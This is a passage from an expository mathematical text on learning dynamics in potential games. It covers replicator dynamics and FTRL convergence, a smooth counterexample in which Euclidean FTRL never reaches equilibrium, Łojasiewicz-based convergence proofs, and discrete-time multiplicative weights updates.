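which is the variance of the payoff of an action drawn from the player's own mixed strategy. Under the replicator dynamics, the potential rises at a rate equal to the sum of these variances over the players. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, write the same quantity, up to a constant factor, as a sum over pairs of actions: the product of the two probabilities times the squared difference in cost. It shows that an action contributes only if the player uses it and its payoff differs from that of another action in use.

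In the coordination game the potential simplifies to φ = 1 − *x* − *y* + 3*xy*, with derivatives 3*y* − 1 and 3*x* − 1. Multiplying each derivative by the matching replicator velocity, *x*(1 − *x*)(3*y* − 1) or *y*(1 − *y*)(3*x* − 1), gives

$$\dot\phi=x(1-x)(3y-1)^2+y(1-y)(3x-1)^2.$$

Each player contributes one squared term. If the second player used the Euclidean regularizer instead and *y* were strictly between 0 and 1, the second term would be ½(3*x* − 1)² and the first would not change.

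| *x* = *y* | Potential | Rate of increase, both replicator | Rate of increase, both Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 1.07 | 0.51 | 1.21 |
| 0.90 | 1.63 | 0.52 | 2.89 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 0.08 | 3.88 |

Both rules start slowly because A and B have almost the same payoff near the mixed equilibrium. Near (A, A), the replicator dynamics slow down because hardly any probability remains on B, and 1 − *x* shrinks roughly like *e*^{−2*t*} without ever reaching zero. The Euclidean players keep speeding up until they reach (A, A), which takes about 1.5 units of time from *x* = *y* = 0.4.

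In matching pennies each player's own movement also pays, but the two gains do not add up to the growth of anything. Under the replicator dynamics the matcher's payoff changes at the rate

$$x(1-x)(4y-2)^2-y(1-y)(4x-2)^2.$$

The first term is the variance of the matcher's payoffs and the second is the variance of the other player's. Each player's progress lowers the other's payoff, so the matcher's payoff can rise or fall.

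### Steepest ascent, with an unusual ruler

The replicator dynamics are a steepest ascent of the potential if we measure distance with the Shahshahani metric. This metric gives a small change *z* in a player's probabilities the squared length Σ*z*ₐ²/*x*ₐ, so a given change counts as longer when it alters a rare action. With two actions, shifting probability *z* from B to A has squared length *z*²/(*x*(1 − *x*)). A player who maximizes the gain from the shift, *z*(*v*_A − *v*_B), minus half its squared length will choose *z* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*v*_A − *v*_B), which is the replicator equation. The dynamics do not follow the ordinary gradient of the potential. In the coordination game they are not the ordinary gradient of any function of *x* and *y*, since that would require ∂*ẋ*/∂*y* = 3*x*(1 − *x*) to equal ∂*ẏ*/∂*x* = 3*y*(1 − *y*) everywhere.

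Legacci and colleagues prove that, in any finite game, every replicator player follows the steepest ascent of their own payoff under this metric. In a potential game, all the players together follow the steepest ascent of φ, a result that goes back to Motoo Kimura's work in population genetics. The sum of the variances in the variance formula is the squared speed of play under the same metric.

### A rule that looks irrational and still climbs

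The argument for general regularizers also covers rules that seem to ignore payoffs. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2024), in *Nested Replicator Dynamics, Nested Logit Choice, and Similarity-Based Learning*, study a large population whose members copy one another but look more often at people whose choices resemble their own. A bus passenger, for instance, compares notes mostly with other bus passengers. With one level of grouping, an action's share grows at the rate

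$$\frac{\dot x_a}{x_a}=\lambda_0\,(v_a-\text{average of everyone})+\lambda_1\,(v_a-\text{average of its group}),$$

where λ₀ and λ₁ are the probabilities of comparing with anyone and of comparing only within the group.

Suppose 80 percent of commuters drive and get a payoff of 0, 10 percent take one bus and get 3, and 10 percent take another bus and get 6. The average payoff is 0.9 overall and 4.5 among bus passengers. If commuters make a quarter of their comparisons with anyone and the rest within their own group, drivers or bus passengers, the first bus's share shrinks at a rate of 0.6, even though its passengers get more than three times the overall average. The share of drivers shrinks at a rate of only 0.225.

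Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that this rule is FTRL with a modified entropy, which adds terms for the shares of whole groups to the usual terms for single actions, so it must climb the potential in a potential game. The rate of increase is λ₀ times the variance across everyone plus λ₁ times the average variance within groups. In the example, the rate is 0.25 × 3.69 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 1.26. All of the increase comes from the second bus, and the decline of the first bus slightly reduces it.

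### From a rising potential to a resting point

A rising potential does not by itself mean that the strategies settle. The standard argument for the replicator dynamics takes five steps.

1. The potential is continuous on a closed and bounded set of strategies, so it has a maximum. A quantity that keeps rising below a ceiling approaches some limit φ∞.
2. A path in a bounded set has limit points, meaning profiles that it approaches arbitrarily closely at arbitrarily late times. By continuity, φ equals φ∞ at all of them.
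3. Let *q* be a limit point, and start a second path there. Paths that start close together stay close for any fixed length of time, so the original path, each time it passes near *q*, goes on to shadow the second path. Every profile on the second path is then a limit point too. The potential is constant along that path, and its rate of change at *q* is zero.
4. The rate of change is a sum of variances, so each variance is zero. At *q*, all the actions a player uses pay the same, and the replicator dynamics do not move. In other words, *q* is a rest point.
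5. The limit points of a bounded path form a connected set. If the game's rest points are isolated from one another, a connected set of them can contain only one. The path converges to that point.

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that moves in one direction along every path and stops only at rest points. The coordination game has five rest points, the four pure profiles and the mixed equilibrium. They are isolated, so every path converges to one of them.

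### Why a better action cannot stay unused

Two of those five rest points, (A, B) and (B, A), are not equilibria. Play stays there only because an action with probability zero always keeps probability zero. The argument still has to rule out play that starts in the interior and ends at a rest point where some unused action would give a higher payoff.

Suppose that it did. Let *a* be an action in use at the limit *q*, and let *b* be an unused action that pays more there. Under the replicator dynamics, the average payoff drops out of the ratio of two probabilities:

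$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_b}{x_a}=v_b-v_a.$$

Once play stays close enough to *q*, the right side remains above some positive number *c*, so the ratio grows at least as fast as *e*^{*ct*}. But *x*ₐ converges to a positive probability and, by assumption, *x*ᵦ converges to zero, so the ratio would have to converge to zero. This contradiction shows that no action unused at *q* would do better, so *q* is a Nash equilibrium.

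For example, if the coordination game starts at *x* = 0.999 and *y* = 0.001, very close to (A, B), the second player's odds of choosing A grow at a rate close to 2. After about 3.1 units of time, *y* passes 1/3, while *x* is still about 0.99. From then on, A gives the first player a higher payoff than B, and play converges to (A, A).

The proof does not use the potential. In any game, if an interior path of the replicator dynamics converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium, and Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove the same for their nested version. If a player starts with some actions at probability zero, the limit is an equilibrium of the smaller game without those actions. The proof does require play to stay near *q* permanently, because if a path kept leaving and returning, the ratio could fall again while it was away.

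### When equilibria form a line

Rest points are not always isolated, even in simple congestion games. Suppose three drivers choose between two identical roads that take 10 minutes per car. If one driver takes the north road and another takes the south road, the third faces 20 minutes either way. The third can go north with any probability *q*, and neither of the others can save time by switching, so each *q* from 0 to 1 gives an equilibrium. The potential is 40 minutes at all of these equilibria, but the first driver's expected time is 10(1 + *q*) minutes, which ranges from 10 to 20. The five steps prove only that play approaches a connected set of rest points, so they do not rule out play drifting back and forth along a segment like this one, with the drivers' expected times never settling.

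Panageas and Piliouras rule out this drift for the replicator dynamics in congestion games where each cost is a linear function of the number of users, and in networks where each pair of neighbours plays a coordination game. Their proof adds a second Lyapunov function that works only near a limit point *q*. It starts from the relative entropy,

$$D(x)=\sum_i\sum_a q_{i,a}\ln\frac{q_{i,a}}{x_{i,a}},$$

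which is zero at *q* and positive elsewhere. Under the replicator dynamics, *D* falls at the rate Σᵢ⟨*v*ᵢ(*x*), *q*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ⟩, the total that players would gain by switching to their strategies in *q* one at a time. In these two classes of games the potential contains products of at most two probabilities, and a quadratic function satisfies an exact identity that turns this into

$$\dot D=-2\big[\phi(q)-\phi(x)\big]+\sum_i\sum_a x_{i,a}\big[u_i(q)-v_{i,a}(q)\big].$$

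The first term is negative, since the potential is still rising towards φ(*q*). In the second, the actions in use at *q* contribute nothing, because they all have payoff *u*ᵢ(*q*). An unused action with a higher payoff contributes a negative amount, so only unused actions with lower payoffs push *D* up. Near *q*, however, the probabilities of those actions shrink at a rate close to their payoff shortfall, so *D* plus twice the sum of these probabilities always falls. The path comes arbitrarily close to *q* at some late time, when this quantity is tiny. The quantity can only fall after that, so the path stays close to *q* and converges to it.

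If the three drivers' probabilities of going north start at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the first driver ends up going north, the second goes south, and the third stays at 0.5. If the third starts at 0.6 instead, it ends a little above 0.6. The starting probabilities determine the point of the segment where each path settles.

The identity fails if, say, travel time grows with the square of the number of cars, because the potential then contains products of three probabilities. Another argument works for every finite potential game. It replaces each probability with its square root, *z*ₐ = √*x*ₐ. Each player's probabilities sum to one, so each player's *z* lies on a sphere, and the Shahshahani metric becomes ordinary distance on that sphere, up to a constant factor. The replicator dynamics become ordinary gradient ascent on a polynomial in the *z*ₐ. Anagnostides and colleagues recall Stanisław Łojasiewicz's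 theorem that gradient ascent on a bounded set converges to a single point if the function is analytic, as polynomials are. The theorem also holds on spheres, so every interior path of the replicator dynamics in a finite potential game converges to a single Nash equilibrium.

### One population, and almost every start

Biologists reached a version of this result earlier, for a single population. In the classical model of selection, the shares are the frequencies of a gene's variants. The fitness of a pair of variants does not depend on which came from which parent, so the payoff matrix is symmetric and the population's average fitness acts as the potential. In continuous time, average fitness rises at twice the variance of fitness. Losert and Akin (1983) proved in *Dynamics of Games and Genes* that every solution of this model converges to an equilibrium, in both discrete and continuous time.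 With the coordination game's payoffs, the share of A follows *ẋ* = *x*(1 − *x*)(3*x* − 1), the same equation as for two players who start with equal probabilities.

The best-known theorem for games with many players comes from *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*. Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009) showed that in every congestion game, continuous-time MWU converges from almost every start to the set of weakly stable equilibria. An equilibrium is weakly stable if, whenever one randomizing player settles on any one of the actions they use, every other randomizing player remains indifferent among theirs. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game fails this test, because a player who knows the other will choose A prefers A. Pure equilibria pass it automatically, and so do the equilibria in the three-driver example, where only one driver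 randomizes.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the costs of the resources are drawn independently at random, then with probability one all weakly stable equilibria are pure. In the example with three drivers, the third driver randomizes only because the two roads tie exactly. If the north road took 11 minutes per car instead of 10, that driver would face 22 minutes there and 20 on the south road, and would stop randomizing. Kleinberg and colleagues' result holds even if players learn at different rates, provided the rates are small enough. Panageas and Piliouras proved a stronger result for the two classes of games they studied, showing that almost every starting point leads to a single weakly stable equilibrium, even when the unstable ones form a continuum.

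All of these theorems concern the entropy regularizer. Step 3 of the limit-set argument assumes that current strategies determine future play, as they do under the replicator dynamics. Under the Euclidean regularizer, future play also depends on how far the scores of unused actions have fallen below those of the actions in use, so convergence needs a different proof. Anagnostides and colleagues give one for finite potential games. They also show that convergence fails for some smooth functions that are not potentials of finite games.

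## Is climbing the potential enough to reach an equilibrium?

Under the Euclidean regularizer, players can stay for some time at a profile that is not an equilibrium. Suppose that in the coordination game the first player's score for A is 4 higher than the score for B, while the second player's score for B is 3 higher than the score for A. With two actions, a player whose scores differ by 1 or more puts all probability on the leading action. The players therefore play (A, B), where both earn 0 and the second player could earn 2 by switching. The second player starts to switch only once B's lead has shrunk from 3 to 1. A pays that player 2 more than B, so this takes one unit of time, during which neither player moves and the potential stays at 0. Over the next unit the second player shifts from B to A, and play settles at (A, A). If both leads had been 1,001, neither player would have moved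 for 500 units.

In October 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues showed that climbing the potential always leads to an equilibrium in finite potential games, but that for some smooth functions the climb never reaches one, even though the function's value keeps rising.

### Current and cumulative gradients

FTRL can serve as a method for maximizing any differentiable function φ on a bounded convex set. The gradient of φ takes the place of the payoff vector. To measure how far a point *x* is from first-order stationarity, Anagnostides and colleagues use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker gap,

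$$\mathrm{gap}(x)=\max_{x'}\ \langle\nabla\phi(x),\,x'-x\rangle.$$

The sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best reply is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria. At (A, B) in the coordination game, the sum is 3 because the first player could gain 1 and the second could gain 2.

The gap depends only on the current gradient, while FTRL acts on the sum of all past gradients. A coordinate that sits at zero after a long run of negative gradients stays there until positive gradients have cancelled the whole deficit. This persistence is useful in predicting ad clicks, for example, where it keeps models sparse because a few favourable observations do not bring a discarded variable back.

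A deficit cannot hold out for ever if play converges. Suppose that the strategies *x*(*t*) tend to a point *x*\*. The gradient then tends to ∇φ(*x*\*), and so does its average over time, *y*(*t*)/*t*, where *y* is the vector of scores. Dividing FTRL's maximization by *t* shows that *x*(*t*) maximizes

$$\Big\langle \frac{y(t)}{t},\,x\Big\rangle-\frac{h(x)}{t}.$$

The penalty becomes negligible as *t* grows, so *x*\* maximizes ⟨∇φ(*x*\*), *x*⟩, and its gap is zero. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm had already proved that in finite games, if play under FTRL converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, whichever regularizer the players use.

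Play can therefore fail permanently to reach an equilibrium only if it never settles. The gradient on an unused coordinate must also keep changing sign, with each positive spell ending before it cancels the deficit. Both must happen while φ climbs towards a finite limit, which forces the motion to become very slow.

### A slow climb along a sine curve

Mathematicians have known since the 1940s that steepest ascent on a smooth surface need not converge to a point. *Non-sufficiency of smoothness in the gradient conjecture* (2024) describes the "Mexican hat" functions, on which the path keeps circling and its limit set is a whole circle. Anagnostides and colleagues use a variant in which the path swings up and down as it approaches a line segment.

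Their function has two coordinates, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Write *s* = 1/(1 − *x*₁), which grows without limit as *x*₁ approaches 1, and let δ = *x*₂ − sin(π(*s* − 1)) be the vertical distance from a sine curve whose waves crowd together near *x*₁ = 1. For *x*₁ < 1, the function is

$$\phi(x_1,x_2)=-e^{-s}+\pi\,a(s)\cos(\pi(s-1))\,\delta-\tfrac12 e^{-s}\delta^2,\qquad a(s)=\frac{s^4e^{-s}}{1+\pi^2s^4\cos^2(\pi(s-1))}.$$

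On the curve, δ is zero and φ equals −*e*^{−*s*}, which rises towards 0 as *s* grows. The middle term tilts the surface beside the curve exactly enough that the direction of steepest ascent points along the curve. A path of steepest ascent that starts at the origin therefore follows the curve forever, with *s* growing at the rate *a*(*s*). The powers of *e*^{−*s*} flatten the surface enough near *x*₁ = 1 to make φ infinitely differentiable there too.

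Each full swing of *x*₂ raises *s* by 2. Integrating 1/*a*(*s*) gives the time it takes:

| Swing | *x*₁ at the end | φ at the end | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | −0.0498 | 89 |
| 2 | 0.800 | −0.0067 | 649 |
| 3 | 0.857 | −0.0009 | 4,800 |
| 4 | 0.889 | −0.0001 | 35,400 |

The durations grow by a factor close to *e*², or about 7.4. Along the path, *x*₂ keeps swinging between −1 and 1, and every point of the segment where *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1 is a limit point.

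This path does not yet fail as measured by the gap. The gradient tends to zero as the path nears the segment, so the gap in these two coordinates does too. Euclidean FTRL and steepest ascent coincide while a path stays in the interior, because the projection changes nothing there. The sine curve provides a motion that never ends and whose timing is known.

### A thousand idle coordinates

Anagnostides and colleagues then add 1,024 auxiliary coordinates *z*ᵢ, each between 0 and 1 and each starting at 0. Every one of them has its own short interval of *x*₂-values, from *l*ᵢ to *r*ᵢ, and contributes the term

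$$z_i\,(x_2-l_i)(r_i-x_2)$$

to the function. The gradient on *z*ᵢ is the product of the two brackets. It is positive while *x*₂ is between *l*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ and negative at all other times. The intervals overlap and together cover everything from −1 to 1, so at every moment *x*₂ lies inside at least one of them. Some idle coordinate therefore always has a positive gradient, and raising it would increase the function.

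For FTRL to leave all the coordinates at zero, each one's cumulative gradient must never become positive. The intervals are narrow enough that during any swing after the first, *x*₂ spends at most a sixteenth as much time near a given interval as it spends away from it. Let *Q* be the time away and *d* the width of the neighbourhood concerned. The gradient is at most *d*²/4 near the interval, and at most −3*d*²/16 away from it. Over a complete swing the cumulative gradient thus falls by at least

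$$\Big(\frac{3}{16}-\frac14\cdot\frac1{16}\Big)d^2Q\approx 0.172\,d^2Q.$$

This is not quite enough, because the positive part of the next swing might come first, and that swing lasts up to 7.4 times as long. Its positive part adds at most 7.4 × *d*²/4 × *Q*/16, or about 0.115*d*²*Q*. The deficit left by the previous swing covers this, and by induction the same holds for every later swing. These estimates would fail if the intervals were twice as wide, which is why the construction needs so many coordinates.

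No deficit has built up at the beginning, so we add another term, −*C* *z*ᵢ *e*^{−*s*} with a large constant *C*. It makes every auxiliary gradient strongly negative during the first two swings, then fades as *s* grows. All the added terms contain a factor *z*ᵢ, so they have no effect on *x*₁ and *x*₂ while the auxiliary coordinates stay at zero, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ keep following the sine curve.

The result is a smooth function on a box with 1,026 dimensions, on which the gap under Euclidean FTRL always stays above a fixed positive constant. Early on, while the term with *C* keeps the auxiliary gradients below zero, the gap comes from *x*₁ and *x*₂, whose gradient has not yet decayed. Once that term has decayed, the gap comes from the idle coordinates.

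We can read the function as a game in which 1,026 players each choose a number from an interval and all receive the same payoff. Every player who moves improves the common payoff, yet after an initial phase there is always some player who would gain by moving but stays still. The game is contrived and unlikely to arise by accident, but it shows that climbing the potential is not always enough to reach an equilibrium. A learning rate that is too large cannot explain the failure, because the game is played in continuous time.

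### Why projected gradient flow escapes

Projected gradient flow, the continuous-time version of projected gradient ascent, follows the current gradient and drops only the part that would lead out of the feasible set. If a coordinate is at zero and its gradient turns positive, the coordinate starts to rise immediately, however negative the gradient was before. On the function above, the flow leaves the sine curve as soon as the term with *C* is small enough for one auxiliary gradient to become positive.

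The same property guarantees in general that the gap goes to zero under projected gradient flow, where the gap is never more than a constant times the speed of motion. The function rises at least as fast as the square of the speed and is bounded above, so the integral of the squared speed over all time is finite. The speed therefore goes to zero, and so does the gap. Under Euclidean FTRL the function also rises at the rate of the squared speed, but a low speed no longer implies a small gap. At (A, B) in the opening example, the speed was zero and the gap was 3.

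A change to FTRL can also remove the trap. Anagnostides and colleagues point to a lazy version from their earlier work, which moves only if the step is sure to raise the potential by a sufficient amount. It always converges when the potential is smooth. The gains shrink towards zero along the sine curve, so the lazy version eventually stops there. The gradients then stay constant, and the positive ones accumulate until a coordinate moves.

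### What analytic functions rule out

The construction depends on the factor *e*^{−1/(1−*x*₁)}. All its derivatives are zero at *x*₁ = 1, but it is not constant nearby. A function is analytic if it equals the sum of its Taylor series near every point. Analytic functions, which include polynomials, cannot behave this way, because a Taylor series is constant when all the derivatives are zero.

Łojasiewicz's inequality turns this into a statement about slopes. *Semistability and asymptotics of geometric flows* (2026) gives it in the following form. If *f* is analytic and *p* is a point where its gradient vanishes, there are constants *c* > 0 and θ, with ½ ≤ θ < 1, such that for all *x* near *p*

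$$\|\nabla f(x)\|\ \ge\ c\,|f(x)-f(p)|^{\theta}.$$

The surface can be very flat only where its height is very close to the height at *p*. If *f*(*x*) = *x*ᵏ for a whole number *k* of at least 2, the slope is *k* times *f* to the power (*k* − 1)/*k*, so θ is ½ for *x*² and ¾ for *x*⁴. No exponent below 1 works for *e*^{−1/*x*}.

The sine curve shows why θ must be below 1 to guarantee a path of finite length. Along most of the curve, the speed is roughly proportional to *E*, the distance of φ from its limit, which corresponds to an exponent of exactly 1. The path covers another full swing each time *E* shrinks by a factor of *e*², and since *E* never reaches zero, the total length is infinite. An exponent even slightly below 1 would make the length finite.

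### The proof, face by face

By the positive theorem, if φ is analytic around a bounded polytope (a region with finitely many flat sides), then the path of Euclidean FTRL on that polytope has finite length and converges to a single point where the gap is zero. The strategy space of a finite game is such a polytope, and the potential is a polynomial and therefore analytic. So in every finite potential game, Euclidean FTRL in continuous time converges to a single Nash equilibrium from any initial scores.

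The proof is difficult because players drop actions and take them up again, perhaps infinitely often. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm suspected that the times when this happens could have a positive total duration, but they could not prove it. Anagnostides and colleagues handle the difficulty by looking at the faces of the polytope. In a game, a face consists of all the profiles in which each player uses only certain actions. The coordination game's strategy space is a square, whose nine faces are its four corners, its four edges and the square itself.

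1. At almost every moment, the speed of play is at least the length of the gradient along the smallest face that contains the current profile. An unused action's past can delay its return, but it has no such hold over the actions in use. If their payoffs differ, probability moves between them at once.
2. Let ℓ be the limit of the rising potential. On each face, the potential is again analytic, so Łojasiewicz's inequality holds near every point of the face where the potential equals ℓ and the gradient along the face vanishes. Where that gradient does not vanish, the inequality is trivial. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover all the points with value ℓ, and there are finitely many faces, so we can take the worst constants among them. One *c* and one θ then serve for all faces, and it no longer matters how often play passes from one to another.
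3. Let *E* = ℓ − φ(*x*(*t*)) be the remaining shortfall. Late in play, steps 1 and 2 give ‖*ẋ*‖ ≥ *cE*^θ whenever *E* is positive. The shortfall falls at the rate ‖*ẋ*‖², so

$$-\frac{d}{dt}E^{1-\theta}=(1-\theta)E^{-\theta}\|\dot x\|^2\ \ge\ c(1-\theta)\|\dot x\|.$$

Integrating shows that the length of path still to come is at most *E*^{1−θ}/(*c*(1 − θ)). A path of finite length converges.

4. Since the path converges, the averaging argument about *y*(*t*)/*t* applies, and the limit has zero gap.

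Corners need a separate argument in step 2, because a corner has no direction along which a gradient could be positive. The potential at a corner either equals ℓ or differs from it by a fixed amount. In the opening example ℓ is 2 and the potential at (A, B) is 0, so play cannot be at (A, B) once the potential has risen close to 2. If play reached a corner with value ℓ, it would have to stay there, and by step 4 that corner would be an equilibrium.

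The inequality also implies a rate. For a gradient flow with θ above ½, *Semistability and asymptotics of geometric flows* shows that the shortfall decays at least as fast as *t*^{−1/(2θ−1)}, which is 1/*t*² when θ is ¾. The differential inequality in step 3 gives the same rate for Euclidean FTRL. This rate helps little in predicting how long a particular game will take, because the bound applies only from some late time onwards, and the theorem does not specify that time or how small *c* may be.

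### Entropy on smooth objectives

The counterexample does not carry over directly to the entropy regularizer. With entropy, each *z*ᵢ would shrink exponentially with its deficit but never reach zero. The terms containing *z*ᵢ would then disturb *x*₁ and *x*₂, and even a tiny disturbance matters because the surface is almost flat. Anagnostides and colleagues say that extending the construction to such regularizers would need additional ideas, but they expect it to extend to others that, like the Euclidean one, can hold a coordinate at the boundary.

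There is some evidence on each side. In favour of convergence, *On generalized KKT points for the Motzkin-Straus program* (2023) shows that the replicator dynamics converge to a stationary point from every interior start for a family of quadratic functions on the set of probability distributions. But quadratic functions are analytic, so the result doesn't cover the non-analytic functions that caused the trouble under the Euclidean regularizer.

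By contrast, Chen, Li and So (2024) show in *Spurious Stationarity and Hardness Results for Bregman Proximal-Type Algorithms* that mirror descent with entropy-like regularizers can stay for a long time near points that are not stationary. Their simplest case amounts to one player with two actions whose payoffs always differ by 1. Under MWU with step size 1, the odds of the better action grow by a factor of *e* per round, so a player who starts with odds of *e*^{−100} needs 100 rounds to reach even odds. They prove that play can stay near any non-stationary corner of the feasible set in this way for any chosen number of rounds. In a potential game, these corners are the pure profiles that are not equilibria.

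Mirror descent can get stuck near a false stationary point even when it starts far away. In a nonconvex example with two variables, mirror descent with the regularizer −Σ ln *x*ₐ started far from the bad corner, drifted towards it and stayed there for more than 5,000 steps. Projected gradient descent reached the optimum in fewer than 50. *On exploration of an interior mirror descent flow* (2025) finds that the same false stationary points belong to the stable set of a continuous-time version of mirror descent.

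These traps are weaker than the one on the sine curve because Chen and colleagues prove only that they can last for any finite time, however long. It is not known whether entropic FTRL on a smooth function can keep a positive gap forever.

### Other regularizers in finite games

In finite potential games, convergence has been proved for both the entropy and Euclidean regularizers. The entropy proof uses the square-root substitution, and the Euclidean proof uses the geometry of projection. Neither proof covers every regularizer. For −Σ ln *x*ₐ, for example, the matching substitution is the logarithm, which maps probability zero to minus infinity. The transformed strategy set is then unbounded, so the substitution argument, which needs a bounded set, no longer applies.

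Weaker results hold more widely. *Riemannian game dynamics* (2016) studies rules that follow the steepest ascent under some measure of distance. FTRL is such a rule when its regularizer is infinitely steep at the boundary. If a rule of this kind varies continuously over the whole strategy space, all its limit points in a potential game are restricted equilibria, meaning equilibria of the smaller game with only the actions in use. If the restricted equilibria are isolated, play converges to one of them, and that limit is a Nash equilibrium.

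When equilibria form a continuum, an analytic potential helps establish convergence in the interior. *On Gradient like Properties of Population games* (2014) proves, for a class of population processes with an analytic potential, that a path with a limit point in the interior converges to that point. The argument works as long as the angle between the direction of motion and the gradient stays below 90 degrees by a fixed margin. FTRL with a smooth, steep regularizer meets this condition near any interior point, so the same reasoning applies. Near the boundary the angle can approach 90 degrees, because the rule hardly changes the probabilities of rare actions, however high their payoffs. For these regularizers, it remains an open question whether play could drift forever along a continuum of restricted equilibria at the boundary, where some actions have probability zero.

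## Does convergence survive when players update in discrete rounds?

In continuous time, players respond to payoffs as they change, and their gains raise the potential. In discrete rounds, each player responds to what the others did in the last round, but the others are changing their actions too. Two drivers who both leave a crowded road can therefore meet again on the other one, and keep switching together forever. Players who follow FTRL avoid this if their steps are below a size we can calculate.

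### The gain from one update

The standard regularizers are strongly convex, which means that at a distance *d* from the point of contact, *h* lies above its tangent by at least *d*²/2. Distance is Euclidean for the Euclidean regularizer and the sum of the absolute changes in probability for entropy. A player's FTRL objective is therefore at least *d*²/(2η) below its maximum at a distance *d* from the maximizer.

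The continuous-time argument compared two successive strategies, each the best one for its own scores, and added the two inequalities that express this. Strong convexity now adds ‖*x*ᵗ⁺¹ − *x*ᵗ‖²/(2η) to the smaller side of each inequality. Between the two strategies, the scores change by the latest payoff vector *v*ᵗ, so the sum becomes

$$\langle v^{t},x^{t+1}-x^{t}\rangle\ \ge\ \frac1\eta\,\|x^{t+1}-x^{t}\|^2.$$

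The left side is the player's gain from the update if nobody else moved, and it is at least the squared length of the step divided by the step size. In the first round of the coordination game worked out earlier, A's payoff was 0.2 higher than B's and the probability of A rose from 0.400 to 0.449. The gain was 0.0098, just above the bound of 0.0095.

If players update one at a time, the potential changes by exactly the updating player's gain, so it can never fall, however large the step size. Anagnostides and colleagues prove the inequality in their earlier paper on lower bounds for FTRL and also use it to study simultaneous updates.

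### Moving together

When everyone updates at once, the gains that players expect from moving alone add up to the slope of the potential times the joint step. The slope may change along the way. Let *L* bound how fast it changes, so that moving a distance *d* changes the gradient by at most *Ld*. The loss from this change is then at most *L*/2 times the squared length of the step, and

$$\phi(x^{t+1})-\phi(x^{t})\ \ge\ \Big(\frac1\eta-\frac L2\Big)\|x^{t+1}-x^{t}\|^2.$$

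Anagnostides and colleagues require η ≤ 1/*L*, which makes the bracket at least 1/(2η). The potential still rises for any η below 2/*L*.

Suppose two drivers choose between two identical roads, where a driver's delay is ½ when alone on a road and 1 when sharing it. The potential, which drivers lower here, is 1 plus half the probability that they share a road. If their probabilities of going north change by *s* and *t*, the change in the potential is its linear estimate plus *st*. For MWU this gives *L* = ¼, so the theorem covers step sizes up to 4 and the inequality covers step sizes up to 8. With *n* drivers and the same delay per car, each driver reacts to *n* − 1 others and *L* grows to (*n* − 1)/4. For 101 drivers, the theorem's limit on the step size, 1/*L*, is 0.04.

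Since the potential is bounded, its increases have a finite sum, and so do the squared lengths of the steps. The steps therefore shrink to zero, and the potential has the same value at every limit point of play. If play converges to a single profile, that profile is a Nash equilibrium by the averaging argument from continuous time.

The inequality does not prove that play converges, because shrinking steps can still add up to an infinitely long path. A short step also does not mean that the players are close to equilibrium, because a player with a long record in favour of one action is slow to leave it after another starts to give a higher payoff.

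We can say more about MWU because its next strategies depend only on the current ones, so every limit point is a fixed point of the update. If the fixed points are isolated, play converges to one of them because its steps shrink. The odds argument used for the replicator dynamics then shows that this point is a Nash equilibrium if play starts in the interior. Under the Euclidean regularizer, old scores also affect the next move. The convergence proof for that case used continuous time, and the inequality alone does not prove convergence in discrete rounds.

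The derivation also assumes that η stays constant, but players who want vanishing regret reduce it over time. If they give each new payoff vector a smaller weight γₜ when adding it to the total, the same proof works with γₜ in place of η. If they instead multiply the whole total by a shrinking η, they also reduce the influence of earlier payoffs, which can pull a strategy back towards the uniform distribution even when that lowers the player's payoff.

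### Two versions of multiplicative weights

Textbooks describe two versions of MWU that look nearly the same. Given an action's cost *c* and a learning rate ε between 0 and 1, the linear version multiplies the action's probability by 1 − ε*c*, and the exponential version multiplies it by (1 − ε)ᶜ. Both then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. At ε = 0.01 and a cost of ½, the factors are 0.99500 and 0.99499. The exponential version is the MWU used so far, with step size η = −ln(1 − ε).

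At high rates the two versions behave very differently. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that the linear version lowers the potential of a congestion game in every round until play reaches a rest point. Each player may use a different constant rate ε, as long as 1 − ε*c* stays positive for every possible cost *c*. If the rest points are isolated, play from any interior start converges to a Nash equilibrium.

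Their proof uses an inequality that Leonard Baum and J. A. Eagon published in the 1960s. Let *P* be a polynomial with nonnegative coefficients in the players' probabilities, and replace each probability by

$$x_a\ \longmapsto\ \frac{x_a\,\partial P/\partial x_a}{\sum_b x_b\,\partial P/\partial x_b}.$$

This update always raises *P*, unless it changes nothing. The Baum–Welch algorithm, which fits hidden Markov models to data, relies on the same fact. To apply it to a game, we need a polynomial whose derivatives are proportional to 1 − ε*c*. For the two drivers, let *x* and *x̄* be the first driver's probabilities of going north and south, and *y* and *ȳ* the second driver's. The polynomial

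$$Q=\Big(\frac1\varepsilon-1\Big)(x+\bar x+y+\bar y)+\tfrac12\,(x\bar y+\bar x y)$$

has the derivative 1/ε − (1 + *y*)/2 with respect to *x*, and (1 + *y*)/2 is the expected cost of going north. The first term of *Q* is constant because probabilities sum to one. When *Q* rises, the probability that the drivers take different roads must therefore rise, so the potential falls.

Palaiopanos and colleagues also give a general formula for *Q*, but it does not quite work as printed because it can produce negative coefficients. For these two drivers it includes the term −½*xy*, because it subtracts the potential of a shared road, 3/2, from the largest individual cost, 1. The polynomial above avoids the problem. In any congestion game, we can make all the coefficients nonnegative by adding large enough constants, which corresponds to choosing small enough learning rates. The proof is therefore sound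 for small rates but does not cover rates near the largest allowed value.

The exponential version can fail to converge when rates are large. Palaiopanos and colleagues set ε = 1 − *e*⁻¹⁰ in the game with two identical roads, which makes the step size 10, and start both drivers with the same probability *x* of going north. For all *x* outside a set of measure zero, play approaches a cycle in which each driver goes north with probability 0.145 in one round and 0.855 in the next.

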